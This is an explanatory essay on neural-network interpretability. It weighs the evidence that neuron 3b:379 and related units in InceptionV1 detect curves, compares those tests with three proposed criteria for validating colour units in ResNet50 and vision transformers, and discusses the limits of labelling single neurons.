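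Weak activations matter because they are much more common than strong ones. When the team adjusted for this, most of the patches labelled as curves activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, which can easily outnumber real examples of a rare concept, and so did not report precision and recall.

They instead weighted each activation $a$ by its size as well as by how often it occurs, $p(a)$:

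$$\text{contribution}(a)=a\,p(a)$$

By this measure, an activation of 500 on 1% of patches counts as much as an activation of 50 on 10% of them. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The team thought labelling errors and noisy images explained the rest.

The other 45% is the weakest part of the case for purity. Later layers receive the weak activations too, and a secondary function could be hidden among them. *Zoom In* makes the more cautious claim that any other stimuli that make these neurons fire are rare or cause weaker activations. The evidence supports this claim much better.

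### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

The team also wrote a program that draws curves with a chosen radius and orientation. Some of these drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The drawings contain no clocks, wheels or fur, so this response is the best evidence for causality. The neuron responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and its response didn't depend on colour or whether the shape was filled in, which supports generality.

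The neuron also responded partially to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations. The team treats a straight edge as a curve of infinite radius, but the neuron might respond to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, they drew angles from two straight lines. The neuron responded when one of the lines matched its preferred orientation, and responded most when the whole angle resembled its preferred curve. The team then rounded the corner in stages, and the strongest activation rose at each stage. This rules out the rival explanation for angles, but it is impossible to test every other shape.

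The drawings also showed that barely visible changes to a curve's radius or orientation could shift the activation by several standard deviations, and the team called the neurons fragile. The evidence therefore supports the generality claim only for ordinary curves.

The team also rotated photographs that excited one curve neuron. As a picture turned, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. Rotation changes neither the subject nor the colours of a picture, so a neuron that detected clocks should have kept firing. The test supports the claim that the curve itself makes the neuron fire, as well as the claim about the family of neurons.

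However, the ten neurons don't quite cover every orientation. The team's chart has two large gaps and some smaller ones, which they say are partly filled by other neurons that respond to curves in two different orientations. The claim that this layer has a full set of curve neurons therefore depends on counting some of these neurons too. Gorton later found SAE features for some of the missing orientations.

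### The weights and the hand-built replacement

The remaining tests used the network's weights. Edge detectors in the earliest layers feed line detectors and simpler curve detectors, and these feed the ten curve neurons. Olah and his coauthors looked at the 5-by-5 grid of weights between a simpler curve detector and one of the ten. When the two had similar orientations, the large positive weights formed the shape of the curve, so the later neuron responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. The weights were negative when the orientations were opposed.

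The simpler detectors in the previous layer also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but the ten neurons in mixed3b don't. We would expect this difference if detectors for opposing orientations inhibit those ten neurons.

This is good evidence for causality, because it shows how curves make the neuron fire. It also bears on purity, since the team saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing. But *Zoom In* says the team didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. A thousand weights of 0.01 can add as much to the sum as ten weights of 1. The small weights would matter most when the main inputs are weak, and weak activations are the ones that most need explaining. The grids are also approximations, because each one combines two sets of weights and ignores a ReLU between them.

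The team then looked at which later neurons take input from the curve neurons and found detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, with weights arranged as one would expect. This suggests that the network uses the neurons as curve detectors. It is weaker evidence than an intervention, because weights alone don't show how much the final classification depends on the curve neurons. None of the seven arguments in *Zoom In* involves removing a curve neuron and measuring how the network's answers change.

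*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports the most unusual test, which compared the curve neurons with a replacement built by hand. Olah's 2020 slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a small Python program that filled in about 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, leading up to curve detectors. He set the weights from the team's account of the algorithm, without copying the originals. Much of the work was repetition, because a detector for one orientation is nearly a rotated copy of the next.

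The hand-built artificial neurons responded much as the originals did to drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations. If the team's account had left out something essential for detecting simple curves, the artificial neurons should have failed. But they didn't handle colours and textures as well as the originals, so the test gives little support to the claim that the neurons detect curves regardless of colour and texture. It also doesn't show that the account is complete, because the originals may do other things that a comparison on drawn curves wouldn't detect. A stricter test would be to replace the originals in InceptionV1 with the artificial neurons and measure how much accuracy the network loses.

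The evidence justifies calling 3b:379 a curve detector when it fires strongly. Weak firing shows much less about what is in the picture.

### Three criteria for colour neurons

Researchers had reported colour-selective neurons for years. In *Color Representation in CNNs*, Rafegas and Vanrell (2017) used a method from physiology to measure how selectively each neuron responded to colour in ImageNet photographs and in synthetic versions of them. They found colour and shape strongly entangled in the deeper layers, for example in responses to a blue sky surrounding an object. A test that varied only the colour might label such a neuron "blue" and miss its response to shape. In CLIP, *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found many neurons that are selective for text, especially in the deepest layers, and fewer that it calls multimodal colour neurons.

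According to *A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models*, a study listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, nobody had validated these units against several explicit standards at once. It proposes three such standards, which it calls completeness, falsifiability and relevance. The abstract names the criteria but doesn't define them. On an ordinary reading of the words, they would mean:

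- Completeness: the explanation covers everything the unit does, including its weak responses and anything that suppresses it.
- Falsifiability: an experiment could prove the explanation wrong.
- Relevance: the unit affects what the network does.

The abstract lists four kinds of experiment. Suppose the explanation is that a unit is "excited by red, in any object". Ablation would test relevance. Controlled synthetic stimuli could be plain patches that differ only in hue, and the explanation would be false if the unit responded more to green patches than to red ones.

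Natural image categorisation presumably means sorting photographs by what the unit responds to, which would show whether the label also works outside the laboratory. It could instead mean the network's own classification of photographs. Interventions on the input might include recolouring a red fire engine blue. If the unit kept firing, it would be responding to fire engines or to something else in the picture, not to red.

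Using these methods, the study reports that five units in ResNet50 and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/32, satisfy all three criteria. The abstract doesn't give the scores, the pass marks or the number of candidates that failed. The result supports the study's conclusion that people can understand some single units under strict standards, but it doesn't show how common such units are.

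The five include excitatory, bimodal and inhibitory units. An inhibitory unit's activation falls when its colour appears, so the photographs that activate it most may have nothing in common except the absence of that colour. The usual list of top examples would then be nearly useless for labelling it.

"Bimodal" has a precise meaning in research on colour vision. In *Neural mechanisms of color encoding in macaque V1 at the center of gaze*, researchers measured how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex responded to hues around the colour wheel. If $\theta$ is the angle on the wheel, they sorted the neurons by which of two patterns fitted better:

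$$r(\theta)=m+A\cos(\theta-\theta_0)\qquad\text{or}\qquad r(\theta)=m+A\cos\big(2(\theta-\theta_0)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the average response, $A$ is the strength of the tuning and $\theta_0$ is a preferred hue. A unimodal neuron follows the left-hand pattern and has one preferred hue, while a bimodal neuron follows the right-hand pattern and has two, on opposite sides of the wheel. Of 595 neurons, 110 were tuned to colour, and only three of those were bimodal. The units in the vision models may be bimodal in a looser sense, with two preferred regions that aren't exactly opposite.

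### Comparing the two standards

The two sets of tests cover different parts of the ladder of claims from firing to computation:

| Question | Curve neurons | Colour units |
|---|---|---|
| Does the unit respond to the property itself? | Drawn curves, rotated photographs, contributions from earlier neurons | Synthetic stimuli, changes to the input |
| Does the explanation cover the rest of its behaviour? | Hand-labelled patches across the activation range, with weak firing partly unexplained | Required under "completeness" |
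| Does the network use it? | Weights to later neurons | Ablation |
| How does the network compute it? | Weights from earlier neurons, hand-built replacement | Not among the listed experiments |
| How widely was this tested? | Ten neurons, mainly one, in one network | Five units in three networks |

The curve studies explain unusually well how the neurons work, but they rely on weights to show that the network uses those neurons. The ablation of curve-selective neurons that Leavitt and Morcos proposed would supply the missing evidence. The colour study includes an ablation, but its listed methods don't explain how the network computes colour. An engineer who plans to edit a unit needs the ablation more, while someone who wants to know when a detector might fail on new inputs would learn more from the weights.

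Purity is a property of the neuron, while completeness is a property of the explanation. A bimodal colour unit can have a complete explanation that names two hues, but whether the unit is pure depends on whether two hues count as one function. A curve neuron could be pure even if the label "curves" is incomplete because it omits the comb-like lines. Completeness seems the better requirement for explanations, though purity matters more to someone who wants to use the neuron as an alarm.

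A neuron's label gains support when risky predictions based on it come true, as when the curve team predicted that rounder shapes would excite the neuron more than angles. Being falsifiable is not enough, because "this neuron detects bananas" is falsifiable even if the neuron never responds to a banana.

Anyone repeating either set of tests on a transformer must also decide what counts as a unit. *IRIS* (2026), a study of how vision transformers respond to orientation, notes that their representations don't easily divide into units, so it measures tuning in three ways. One uses the running list of numbers for each image patch, which has no natural set of axes, and another uses the hidden neurons of the feed-forward layers. The abstract of the colour study doesn't specify which kind of unit it tested in the two transformers, and a correct label for one kind isn't evidence about the other.

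### What the two cases leave open

Both cases concern simple visual properties. A tester can describe a curve with an angle and a radius, and a hue with one number, then generate as many examples as needed. Neurons can also respond to properties that people wouldn't have guessed in advance. The team's *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes fifteen neurons in an early layer that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, and a program can draw examples of this too.

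More complex features are harder to test in this way. Olah asks how anyone would know that neuron 4b:409 detects dog heads and not just snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. The computed images show eyes, snout and fur in roughly the right places, which makes "dog head" more plausible. *Zoom In* suggests that researchers could use a 3D model to draw dog heads from different angles. It also suggests that tests based on weights get no harder for complex features. A label like "deception" is even harder to test, because nobody can generate lies by varying a few numbers and be sure that nothing else has changed.

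A neuron that looks like a curve detector may detect something else. One neuron in the layer after mixed3b seems to respond to upward-facing curves, with some confusing responses at two other angles. The photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the team thinks "tilted circle" describes it better. They admit that such judgements are partly subjective in that layer, where the network shifts from detecting shapes to detecting objects.

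The researchers also chose which neurons to study. After years of work on the network, the team understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", according to Olah's slides. Few if any of those 3,000 were tested as much as the curve neurons. One neuron in the network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Another detects cars, but the next layer spreads that information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

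Colour units may be much more common than five validated examples suggest. Tětková (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label units in four vision transformers, each with 12 layers of 768 units, and found that early-layer units mainly respond to colours. But such labels are much less reliable than tested ones, and Yan and colleagues found CLIP-Dissect's labels for a vision transformer unstable. A researcher could estimate how many colour labels are right by running the colour study's tests on 50 randomly chosen units with those labels and reporting both passes and failures.

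Success at explaining single neurons in older networks may not carry over to newer ones. According to research from the Max Planck Institute, single units don't become easier to interpret as vision models get larger and train on more data, and may even become harder.

Labour is the most obvious limit. The curve team expected to need a week and spent months. If ten neurons took one person three months, the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would take more than 11,000 years at the same rate. Researchers can reuse much of the work across related neurons, as they did for the rotated copies in InceptionV1, but language models may not have such symmetries.

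Most of those months went into the harder claims. The team says it understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, from computed images and a few photographs. A quick look followed by a test on new photographs would probably be enough for someone who only wants to find pictures with obvious curves. The claim of purity took far more work, and the team still couldn't fully establish it.
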